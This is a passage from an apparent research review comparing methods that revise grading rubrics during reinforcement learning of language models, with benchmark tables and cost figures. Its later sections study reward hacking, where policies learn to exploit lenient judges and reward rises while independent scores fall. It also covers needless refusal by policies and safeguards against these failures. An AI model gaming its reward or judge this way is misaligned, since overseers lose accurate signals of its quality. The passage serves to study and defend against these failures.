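| Instruction following | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | IFEval | 80.7 | 81.8 | 1.1 |
| Instruction following | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | InfoBench | 85.4 | 87.1 | 1.7 |
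| Instruction following | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | IFBench | 35.6 | 37.1 | 1.5 |
| General prompts | OnlineRubrics | Every step | Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| General prompts | OnlineRubrics | Every step | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0 | 30.4 | 2.4 |
| Writing | EvoRubric | Every visit to the prompt | WritingBench | 65.06 | 67.59 | 2.53 |
| Writing | EvoRubric | Every visit to the prompt | Creative Writing | 41.78 | 45.91 | 4.13 |
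| Writing | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | WritingBench | 57.6 | 59.9 | 2.3 |
| Writing | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | Creative Writing v3 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 1.2 |
| Writing | RARE | When a criterion saturates | WritingBench, out of 10 | 8.26 | 8.34 | 0.08 |
| General generation | RARE | When a criterion saturates | BiGGen Bench, out of 5 | 4.152 | 4.259 | 0.107 |

AMARIS and OnlineRubrics trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, EvoRubric trained Qwen3-8B, and MetaRubric trained Qwen3-4B. For the dental X-rays of MMOral-OPG, MetaRubric used a version that reads images. The AMARIS rows give results for per-prompt rubrics.

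The scores are not equally reliable. *EvoRubric* averages three separate training runs. *MetaRubric* used one run per configuration, and Rezaei and colleagues give a single score for each method. Wu and colleagues report standard deviations for AMARIS, but these measure variation across repeated evaluations, not across separate training runs.

Scores from different studies are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. In a further test of AMARIS, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 62.9 on HealthBench, while EvoRubric's 14-billion-parameter policy scored 46.92. The gap probably reflects differences in test questions and judges more than differences in medical skill.

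### Medicine

The largest gain in the table, 6.24 points in *EvoRubric*, is also one of the best supported. *EvoRubric* trained policies on 3,000 HealthBench conversations with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade their answers to 500 other conversations. A policy that had only learned to score well with its training judge would probably have gained less under a judge from a different company. With three runs of each kind, the gain has a standard error of about 0.45 points.

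On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the same training raised the score by only 0.80 points (standard error 0.56). For a policy with 14 billion parameters, the gains were 2.56 points on HealthBench and 0.93 on LLMEval-Med. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to the kind of answer that scores well on HealthBench.

*MetaRubric* compares its method with GRPO under a static rubric, using three models. It also includes Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. The next table shows how many points MetaRubric gained over each baseline.

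| Benchmark | Over GRPO: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b | Over Dr. GRPO: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 6.00 | 6.80 | 20.40 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 2.46 | 3.19 | 2.61 | −0.26 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| MMOral-X (diagnosis from X-rays) | 2.01 | 2.13 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| MMOral-OPG | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.82 | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.32 |

MetaRubric scored an average of 4.7 points higher than GRPO but only 0.6 points higher than Dr. GRPO, which scored higher in two of the twelve comparisons.

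MetaRubric's gain of 20.40 points over GRPO on PubMedQA is mostly due to a weak baseline. GRPO raised Gemma's accuracy only from 48.0% to 51.6%, while three other algorithms reached 67.8% to 70.8% without revising the rubric. On the 500-question test, MetaRubric beat Dr. GRPO by nine questions with Qwen3-4B, two with Qwen3-8B and six with Gemma.

Normalization magnifies scoring errors in nearly tied groups. If those errors were the main problem in these runs, Dr. GRPO and a clearer rubric may be two ways of limiting the same damage. MetaRubric used ordinary GRPO for its own training, so combining its revisions with Dr. GRPO would show whether the two gains add together.

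The main table compares MetaRubric with a version whose rubric wording and weights are frozen, which isolates the effect of revision better than a comparison with ordinary GRPO. The frozen version did worse than ordinary GRPO, so the main table shows larger gains.

Ding and colleagues trained EvoRubrics, which updates its rubric generator at every step, on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on the benchmark's 1,000 hard conversations. They report that it consistently outperformed static and dynamic rubrics in medicine and on two general benchmarks, MT-Bench and FollowBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the advantage could come from learning that judge's preferences.

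The rubric generator's reward depended partly on rubrics written in advance, but a variant that did not use them still improved the policy. That variant rewarded the generator when revised answers scored higher on the generator's own rubric, so a superficial criterion could earn reward as easily as a useful one.

### Science and research questions

Starting from the same model, AMARIS gained 2.0 points on GPQA-Diamond and OnlineRubrics gained 1.9. They used different training questions, judges and revision methods, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. On GSM8K, where the policy already solved about 80% of the problems, OnlineRubrics gained only 0.6 points.

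Wu and colleagues emphasize that AMARIS leads the best rival method by 2.8 points on GPQA-Diamond. Revision explains only part of that lead, because their static rubrics had already beaten the best rival on this benchmark and on the other six. Across all seven, AMARIS's best scores average 2.7 points above the best rival's, but revision gained only about 1.7 points over static rubrics. The remaining point comes from other differences between the systems.

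Two of the static runs, which both keep the dataset's own rubrics throughout training, show how large such differences can be. One is a baseline that follows *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the other is AMARIS with revision turned off.

| Training with the dataset's fixed rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* baseline | 37.6 | 31.2 |
| AMARIS without revision | 39.5 | 34.0 |
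| Difference | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The static runs differ by about as much as AMARIS gains from revision on GPQA-Diamond, and by more than it gains on HealthBench. In a comparison between a revising method and someone else's static rubric, a difference in set-up can therefore easily look like a benefit of revision.

For research questions, *EvoRubric* trained and tested policies on separate parts of ResearchQA. It beat static rubrics by 3.19 points with 8 billion parameters and 2.02 with 14 billion, both more than five times their standard errors. The study also tested a baseline similar to RLER, the method behind DR Tulu. In this baseline, a separate model updated the criteria using the policy's current answers but was not trained to write better criteria. It beat static rubrics by only 0.51 and 0.32 points, respectively.

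That is not a fair test of RLER itself, because the model that wrote the criteria was no larger than the policy. It is still consistent with RLER's weak results in script writing and role-play. For multi-step search agents, ARCO's ablation gives no evidence about timing, because every version used the same schedule.

### Instruction following and general prompts

OnlineRubrics' most impressive result is on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the policy's answers with another model's. The win rate rose from 46.4% with static human-written rubrics to 55.0% with added criteria. However, judges tend to prefer longer answers, and AlpacaEval also publishes a win rate that corrects for length.

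| Training | Win rate (%) | Win rate corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics, static | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, with a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the policy one step earlier | 55.0 | 30.4 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the untrained policy | 54.0 | 31.5 |

Training on static rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but did not change the length-corrected one, so its apparent benefit came with longer answers. OnlineRubrics improved the corrected win rate by 2.4 or 3.5 points, depending on the version, but a fixed list of general requirements improved it by 2.3. OnlineRubrics had a clearer lead over that list on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where it scored 56.5% against the list's 53.8%.

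Rezaei and colleagues also tested whether the new criteria need to come from comparing answers. In their control, a model read a single answer from the untrained policy and added criteria to the human-written rubric. These criteria could not reflect anything the policy learned during training.

| Test | Static rubrics | Criteria from one untrained answer | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out general prompts, rubric score | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
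| Held-out expert questions, rubric score | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.5 |

*The OnlineRubrics column is for the version that compares the policy with itself one step earlier.*

On the held-out prompts, the control achieved most of OnlineRubrics' gain, so a longer rubric was apparently enough for that much improvement, even without adapting to the policy. On the three public benchmarks, however, the control did worse than static rubrics, while OnlineRubrics did better. Unlike OnlineRubrics, the control uses one answer instead of a pair and takes that answer from the untrained policy. The version of OnlineRubrics that compares the current policy's answers with the untrained policy's came close to the best scores on all three benchmarks, so comparing answers is probably what makes the criteria more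 widely useful.

AMARIS's gains in instruction following depended on which model revised the rubrics. Revision by GPT-5.1 added an average of 1.4 points across the three benchmarks, while revision by GPT-4o added only about 0.5 and produced an IFEval score of 80.3, below the 80.7 with static rubrics. IFEval also leaves little room for improvement. When Wu and colleagues switched the policy to Qwen3-4B, training with AMARIS's shared rubric left the IFEval score at 80.9, the same as before training.

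The AMARIS experiments did not include training Qwen3-4B with static rubrics. AMARIS was 2.2 to 2.4 points better on average than a judge that used a reference answer to give each answer a single score, but that comparison does not separate the benefit of revising a rubric from the benefit of having one.

### Writing

*EvoRubric* trained its writing policies on one collection of prompts and tested them on two benchmarks outside that collection. Revising the rubrics raised scores by 2.53 points on WritingBench and 4.13 on Creative Writing, about four standard errors each. Improvements from revised rubrics are therefore not always limited to tasks close to the training data, although in medicine the gain almost disappeared on the second benchmark.

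The evidence from AMARIS is weaker. Its gain of 1.2 points on Creative Writing v3 is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.48 between evaluations of the same trained model. The choice of revising model also had the opposite effect from the one in instruction following. With per-prompt rubrics, the writing policies trained with GPT-4o as the reviser scored higher than those trained with GPT-5.1, at 61.1 against 59.8 on WritingBench and 43.1 against 42.3 on Creative Writing v3. Either the stronger model is no better at revising criteria for writing, or separate training runs differ by a point or so by chance.

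WritingBench is the only one of the seven benchmarks on which AMARIS did better with a shared rubric than with per-prompt ones. The shared rubric scored 60.4 against 59.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 75.0 against 73.8 with Qwen3-4B. Tian and colleagues had already found that static rubrics worked better when shared than when written per prompt in video script writing. General standards of style and structure may apply to most writing prompts, whereas a medical question needs criteria specific to its facts.

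RARE, the only method in the main table that revises on a trigger, made small gains outside video scripts. It gained 0.08 points on WritingBench's ten-point scale, or 0.8 out of 100, and 0.107 points on BiGGen Bench, or about 2 out of 100. On video scripts, which Tian and colleagues designed it for, it gained 3.82. The scheduled methods' gains cover a similar range, so these results provide no evidence that triggered revision gains more.

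### How much revision adds to training

Training on a static rubric usually improves a policy far more than revising the rubric does afterwards. The last column shows how much of the total improvement over the untrained model came from revision.

| Method and test | Untrained | Static rubric | Revised rubric | Share from revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMARIS, average of seven benchmarks | 46.3 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 19 |
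| OnlineRubrics, general prompts | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 28 |
| OnlineRubrics, expert questions | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 29 |
| EvoRubric, 14 billion parameters, average of five benchmarks | 54.53 | 59.05 | 61.13 | 32 |
| EvoRubric, 8 billion parameters, average of five benchmarks | 48.30 | 52.90 | 56.28 | 42 |
| MetaRubric, HealthBench-Hard | 8.83 | 9.85 | 13.02 | 76 |

RARE's share on video scripts was 31%, so most methods fall between 20% and 40%. MetaRubric is the exception because its frozen version hardly improved the policy. With ordinary GRPO as the static baseline, MetaRubric's share drops to 59%, which is still high.

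Starting with a better rubric can improve results as much as revising it. Rezaei and colleagues also trained policies on static rubrics written by o3-mini, a language model. Policies trained on human-written rubrics scored 2.2 points higher on general prompts and 2.1 higher on expert questions, and revision with OnlineRubrics added another 2.2 and 2.3 points. *EvoRubric* compared starting rubrics and also found that a better one helped about as much as revision. The results are less consistent on public benchmarks, where human-written rubrics led to slightly lower scores than o3-mini's on GPQA-Diamond.

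Which model revises the rubric matters more than how often it does so. *EvoRubric* tested an untrained rubric generator and a trained one, both of which updated the criteria as the policy changed. Compared with static rubrics, the untrained generator raised the average score across the five benchmarks by 0.29 points with the smaller policy and 0.02 with the larger. The trained generator raised it by 3.38 and 2.08 points, respectively.

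An ablation supports this explanation. When EvoRubric kept generating and selecting new criteria but no longer trained the generator directly, its score fell by 3.55 points on HealthBench and 3.82 on LLMEval-Med. Those drops would put it above static rubrics on HealthBench but about 3 points below them on LLMEval-Med, where revising rubrics with a poor generator was apparently worse than not revising them. AMARIS and OnlineRubrics do well without training a generator, but they rely on GPT-5.1 and o3-mini, which are much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter policy they help train.

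EvoRubric's gain was smaller for the larger policy, although static rubrics improved both policies by about 4.5 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The largest policy in any of these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether revision still helps when the policy is as capable as the model that revises its rubric.

### Safety behaviour

These experiments barely tested whether policies refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and express uncertainty when they lack the answer. The most direct comparison is between the rubrics on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where RACE's scored 41.6% and EvoLM's 43.5%. This was the only one of the six parts on which RACE scored lower. The difference is small, and it does not show how safely either policy behaves.

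AMARIS provides indirect evidence about excessive refusal. Wu and colleagues classified the main fault in each of the 334 steps at which the system revised a shared rubric to counter bad behaviour. These steps came from training in science, medicine and instruction following.

| Training steps | 1–80 | 81–160 | 161–240 | 241–320 | 321–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive revisions | 126 | 92 | 57 | 38 | 21 |
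| Those mainly about needless refusal | 20 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Share (%) | 16 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 24 |

Needless refusal became less common as a reason for revision, but other faults declined faster, so its share rose. Sycophancy, meaning here agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, fell from 17 steps in the first period to one in the last. These numbers come from summaries written by a language model. They are not refusal rates, and a run with a static rubric might have shown the same trends.

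In one medical example, a user had missed a dose of amoxicillin and asked whether to double the next one. The policy declined to give dosing advice and referred the user to a doctor or pharmacist. Its rubric rewarded avoiding harmful advice and avoiding definite changes to a dose when the context was insufficient, so a refusal could earn credit for both. Revising the rubric led to a more helpful answer, in which the policy told the user not to double the dose and explained when to take the missed one and when to skip it.

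The same process could make a policy less cautious where caution is needed. In AMARIS's shared rubrics, the average number of safety criteria fell from 4.00 in the first 80 steps to 2.20 in the last 80, while the average total number of criteria grew from 20.10 to 22.75, so the share of safety criteria fell from about a fifth to about a tenth. This may be harmless if the policy had already learned what the safety criteria required, or if the remaining ones carried more weight. None of the seven benchmarks tests whether the policy still refuses dangerous requests.

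The other studies can't fill this gap. Rezaei and colleagues selected their general prompts to be safe, so the policy had little reason to refuse. *MetaRubric* reports only the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, not whether answers asked for missing information or communicated clearly. To measure the effect of revision on safety, an experiment would need to test policies trained with static and revised rubrics on both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. With only one kind of request, a policy could score well by always refusing or never refusing.

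## How a changing rubric goes wrong, and the safeguards

Even a rubric with the right criteria can train the policy badly if the judge gives credit for content missing from the answer. Revising the rubric can also drop requirements that the policy still needs, undo earlier edits, or adjust the criteria to the policy's habits. The training reward can keep rising in all of these cases, so it is not a reliable way to detect them.

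### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* describes two ordinary training runs of an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-5.4-mini. A panel of three stronger models scored answers to held-out prompts, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

A deletion test checked whether the judges' awards depended on the answers' content. The test used 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer, one without the content the criterion required and one without some generic statements irrelevant to the criterion. The table shows how often each judge still gave credit.

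| Judge | Required content removed (%) | Generic statements removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

The right-hand column is the control, since any edit can change a judge's decision. Deleting the required content lowered the award rate by only 11 points more than deleting filler with GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 points more with GPT-5.4-mini. The 82% and 70% figures show how often a judge overlooks an omission when the rest of the answer still sounds appropriate, not how many of all awards in training were false. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left part of the required content in place, the true rates are somewhat lower.

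One wrongly awarded point can make GRPO reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose two answers to the carbon dioxide question deserve two of three points and two deserve one. The weaker answers should each have an advantage of −1. If the judge gives one of them an extra point for an explanation it doesn't contain, that answer's advantage becomes +0.58, and training makes the answer more probable.

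No revision schedule fixes this, because the same judge applies the new criteria. A saturation trigger can make it worse. RARE replaces a criterion when all eight answers get full marks, so a lenient judge could cause it to drop a requirement that the policy has never met.

The remedy in *MetaRubric* is to cap the credit for a criterion at the lowest of the judge's three scores:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

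An answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study has coverage, because it states a sample size, but it doesn't satisfy the criterion. If the criterion is to ask where the patient lives, an answer that only remarks on regional differences should get zero for coverage, though it may get a satisfaction score it doesn't deserve.

Two further limits apply to the whole answer. The rubric score cannot exceed a rating of how well the evidence supports the answer's claims overall. The reward is this capped score multiplied by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. If the rubric score is 0.9, overall support is 0.6 and Q is 0.5, the capped score is 0.6 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

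The same judge produces all three scores for each criterion, so it may make the same mistake in all three. Taking the minimum also penalizes a good answer if even one of its scores is too low. If each score were independently right 95% of the time, a fully correct answer would get full credit only 86% of the time. In the earlier ablation, removing the evidence checks lowered the benchmark scores, but a more direct test would repeat the deletions with the capped score.

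### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves out something important. To find judge errors, they have three stronger models grade the same answers with the same rubric. To find gaps in the rubric, they compare strong judges that use the rubric with strong judges that rate the answers without one.

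One study trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on static rubrics in medicine and science, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, it calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected.

| Training judge and domain | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credits that the whole panel rejected (%) |
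|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could occur without the policy learning to exploit the judge, because once a policy stops improving, few of its new credits are genuine and the judge's random errors make up a larger share of them. But random errors at a constant rate would not keep raising the total reward, which climbed while the panel's score levelled off. HealthBench scores are consistent with the panel's. Under the weaker judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while under the stronger judge they were still improving at the last checkpoint.

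Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited the answer with something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. Revision can help with some of these errors, for example by splitting a criterion that asks for two things. Both judges made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors overall, so clearer criteria should help a strong judge too.

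The second comparison exposed a fault that remained even after training with the stronger judge. Models that judged with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged without it preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The preference for the untrained policy is more notable because language-model judges usually favour longer answers. Most of the rubrics' criteria rewarded including certain content, and few penalized what a policy might add to get that credit. This may explain the result, though Mahmoud and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

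If stronger judges reject the credits under the same rubric, developers need a better judge or clearer wording. If those judges accept the credits but prefer an older policy's answers when judging without the rubric, the rubric needs a new criterion or different weights. Researchers can test such diagnoses with the testbed from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds known biases into the judge so that they know in advance which weakness the policy may exploit. The paper also notes that changing rubrics can reduce reward hacking without detecting it.

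### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can also exploit a criterion because meeting it earns the same reward at every step. For instance, opening each answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy a criterion for good organization on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) weaken this incentive without changing the rubric's text. At each training step, they leave out a random share of the criteria and calculate the reward from those that remain, always keeping at least three.

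All answers in a rollout group have to be scored on the same criteria. Otherwise one answer might score higher simply because it wasn't scored on the harder ones. Yang and colleagues therefore randomly select criteria once per group and select again at the next step. On average this leaves the direction of the advantages unchanged before normalization, but it adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

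Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and omits them together, which raises the figure to 50%.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about twenty times as expensive, as the outside judge. The table gives the outside judge's scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

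| Policy size and test | Best score without dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, about 30% omitted | Late average, about 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
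| 1.7 billion, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria omitted. Stopping near the peak, around step 200, would have been much better than continuing with dropout. Selecting the best of many checkpoints always overstates performance somewhat, but chance can hardly explain a ten-point gap.

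In the same study, giving more weight to the criteria whose results varied most within a group of answers worked worse than leaving the rubric unmodified. RLER uses similar variation to decide which added criteria to keep. Relying on variation alone is risky because the criteria that separate the answers may also be the ones the model has learned to exploit in some of them.

Random omission suits requirements that can go unrewarded for a step. Developers could exempt a safety criterion from omission, but that would make the criterion a stable target again.

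### Requirements that leave the rubric

In a follow-up, Tian and colleagues scored new scripts on criteria that had been replaced. These scores also show how well the policy met those criteria at the end of training.

| When the policy wrote the scripts | Single scripts with full marks on the old criteria (%) | Groups in which all eight had full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At replacement | 100.0 | 100.0 |
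| End of the first pass through the data | 86.6 | 56.0 |
| End of training | 90.4 | 66.3 |

Part of the drop after the first row comes from how RARE selects criteria rather than from forgetting. RARE replaces a criterion only after eight perfect scores, so the first row is 100% by definition. Some of those groups got perfect scores by chance, and a second sample from the same policy would have scored lower.

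To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that the policy's pass rates on different criteria are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For criteria that all eight answers have just met, the average pass rate is then 90%, and there is a 53% chance (9 in 17) that eight new answers would all pass. An unchanged policy could thus produce figures close to those in the table. This estimate depends on the assumed even spread. If the policy met most of the replaced criteria nearly every time, selection would explain less of the drop and backsliding would explain more.

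Tian and colleagues could have tested for backsliding by drawing eight extra scripts from the same policy at the time of replacement. Any shortfall in those scripts would be due to selection or inconsistent judging, and any further drop later would suggest backsliding.

Between the last two rows, the rate for whole groups rose in all three kinds of video, for example from 48.0% to 60.7% in 2D animation. Selection can't explain this rise, because both rows use new scripts. The policy was therefore getting better at requirements that had been dropped from these prompts' rubrics, perhaps because other prompts still rewarded similar qualities. At the end of training, all the failures were in a third of the groups, which averaged about 2.3 faulty scripts out of eight.

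Earning full marks nine times out of ten may be good enough for a video script, but not for a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, whether the policy has regressed or always failed that often. Eight consecutive passes are weak evidence that a policy always meets a requirement, because one that fails 31% of the time would still pass eight times in a row about once in twenty tries. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 consecutive passes, and even those are unreliable if the judge gives credit when the warning is missing.

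Requirements like this belong in the permanent core, exempt from any saturation rule. They also need a separate test on prompts that call for them, with a stronger judge or a person checking the answers.

### Edits that reverse, drift or feed on themselves

Wu and colleagues report that AMARIS's memory reduces reversals, such as adding a criterion for brevity and later deleting it. They also found that revising every second step scored slightly higher than revising every step on several benchmarks, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. These differences are too small to show that revising less often prevents reversals.

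A fixed set of saved answers can reveal reversals. Shan and Shao propose scoring such a set repeatedly during training and calculating

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the initial scores

Suppose the initial criterion ranks five answers from best to worst, and the current version swaps the first two and the last two. The rank correlation is 0.8, so drift is 0.2. If the measure were applied to each version of the whole rubric, it would rise and then return toward zero if a later edit undid an earlier one. A steady rise would mean the rubric was moving away from its original standard. Shan and Shao suggest that a large enough change should prompt a new rubric or a human review, but they have not validated the measure.

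This check has several limitations. A revision that lowers every score equally leaves the correlation at 1. The correlation is undefined if all the answers get the same score, so the set must include bad answers. The check also counts a useful new requirement as drift. And if neither the wording nor the judge changes, the scores of saved answers cannot change, even if the policy has learned to game the criterion. Shan and Shao list such gaming as a cause of drift, but only new answers can reveal it.

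Drift toward the policy's own behaviour is especially hard to notice because the rising reward looks like improvement. For instance, if a reviser changed "asks for the patient's location" to "mentions regional differences", the reward would rise although the answers were no better. To detect this, developers can score the same answers under the old and new wording and have someone examine any criterion that has become easier to meet. They can also keep scoring samples of new answers against the initial rubric.

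A feedback loop can form when one model writes both the answers and the criteria. Shan and Shao name this as a risk of systems that update both together, though they don't test it. EvoLM's temporal contrast is vulnerable to this loop because its labels favour newer answers even when the policy has learned to game the rubric. For example, if the policy has started to praise its own advice, the rubric generator learns to reward that habit, and training the policy on the new criteria then strengthens it.

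Using two separate models doesn't break this loop, because the loop runs through the labels that mark which answer is better. Those labels need some evidence from outside the policy, such as the expert answers that SibylSense uses, human preferences, or comparisons by a strong judge that doesn't see the rubric. Freezing the judge keeps one more part of the system fixed, but the judge can still apply a bad criterion as consistently as a good one.

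### Why progress needs a fixed outside test

Revision also makes the training curve discontinuous. If a rubric has six one-point criteria, three of them saturated and three earning 80% on average, the average reward is 0.90. In RARE, new negative criteria earned about 82% of their points on the same scripts. Replacing the three saturated criteria with ones that score at that rate would lower the reward to about 0.81, even though the scripts hadn't changed. An easier rubric could raise the reward just as abruptly.

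Keeping the maximum points constant, as RARE does, keeps the reward's range the same, but points can still become harder or easier to earn. A uniform shift in rewards doesn't affect GRPO, but it does affect rules that use the reward's absolute level. RACE's trigger, for instance, counts only groups with a high mean reward, so a harder rubric can delay the next rubric phase even if the policy is the same. Scoring one set of answers under both versions measures how much the scores change, but it doesn't make a later gain of 0.05 on the new rubric equivalent to the same gain on the old one.

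Even an unbroken reward curve can be misleading. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the largest policy's full-rubric training reward on medical prompts was 98.0 without dropout, 97.8 with about 30% and 97.6 with about 50%, but the outside judge ranked the three runs in the opposite order. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier. With the weaker training judge, the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

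An outside test can show this only if its prompts, criteria and judge stay the same throughout and are not used in training or revision. Yang and colleagues ran theirs every 20 steps, often enough to catch the peak. Tian and colleagues graded every method's scripts on the same twelve metrics, which let them see that two revision methods had done worse than static rubrics. Some of the comparisons should also use no rubric, because a test that uses the training criteria cannot detect what those criteria omit. If developers use the test to choose a checkpoint, they need a second set of prompts for the final result, since the chosen checkpoint's score will be partly due to luck.

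Strong judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question, then compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. The gap's correlations with the panel's score were 0.91 to 0.97, and in every run the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other.

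If the rubric changes, this measure would need one fixed version of it in the prompt; otherwise, an edit could change the gap. The measure also cannot reveal a missing criterion, since it compares the policy only with the policy's own attempt to follow the rubric. It can reduce how often developers need the outside test but can't replace it.

### When to leave the rubric alone

A good static rubric can beat a poor revision rule. Tian and colleagues found that one outperformed their adaptations of MPO and RLER. Wu and colleagues found that retraining with the final rubric held fixed worked nearly as well as live revision. This suggests that developers who find a fault could stop, correct the rubric once and train again, without letting a model edit it during the run.

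A static rubric also applies the same standard to every answer, which makes checkpoints and training runs easier to compare. People can examine it before training starts and test the judge on it with deliberately bad answers. For example, they could run the deletion test on each important criterion and rewrite any that still award credit after the content is removed.

Live revision makes such an audit much harder. *MetaRubric* and Tian and colleagues each report thousands of changed criteria, and nobody is likely to read them all before they influence the policy. In practice, people approve the revision procedure and check a sample of its output.

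The advantage is greatest for shared rubrics. Each kind of video has one shared rubric with six criteria, which a person can study in an afternoon. The per-prompt rubrics cover 5,393 training prompts with at least three criteria each, so even the static version has more than 16,000 criteria, and people can check only a sample of those too.

However, a static rubric does not protect against reward hacking. Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues saw policies decline under a weak judge, and all of those policies were training on static rubrics. Leaving the rubric alone is reasonable when its criteria cover the known faults, the judge applies them reliably, and someone is ready to stop the run when the outside score falls.

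## Costs, and planning the revisions for one training run

Most of the compute used to revise rubrics goes to having models read the policy's answers, not to rewriting the criteria. RARE and RACE base the decision to revise on scores the judge has already given, so the decision takes almost no extra compute. AMARIS has a model diagnose every answer, which takes compute even when the rubric then stays the same.

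### What revision adds to training

A newer system, *HarnessRL* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), does even more checking. During training, it lets models change the criteria, how often each prompt comes up, and the hints that accompany a prompt. One model diagnoses why a reward isn't working, another proposes a change, and a third tests most changes on the current policy before accepting them. The table compares the added cost with that of other methods.

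| Method | When it revises | Added to a run with static rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| RARE, shared rubric | Five times per run | 0.30% more model calls |
| RARE, per-prompt rubrics | On a trigger | 7.80% more model calls |
| AMARIS, shared rubric, in the background | Every step | About 5% more time |
| AMARIS, shared rubric, training waits | Every step | About 92% more time |
| OnlineRubrics | Every step | 26% more time |
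| EvoRubrics | Every step | 78% more time |
| HarnessRL | When a model diagnoses a fault | 56% more time |
| RACE | On a trigger | 80% more judge calls |

RARE's revisions add more judging work than its call counts suggest. Over three runs, Tian and colleagues counted 85,504 judge calls with static rubrics, one for each script. The shared version added 255 calls and the triggered version 6,672, two for each of its 3,336 revisions. But each of those two calls covers all eight scripts in the group. The triggered version therefore increases the number of scripts read by 62%, while the shared version increases it by about 0.6%. The counts also leave out failed calls and the writing of the initial rubrics. Requesting new criteria on every visit to a prompt, as RLER does, would double the number of scripts read, so RARE's trigger avoids some of this extra reading but far from all of it.

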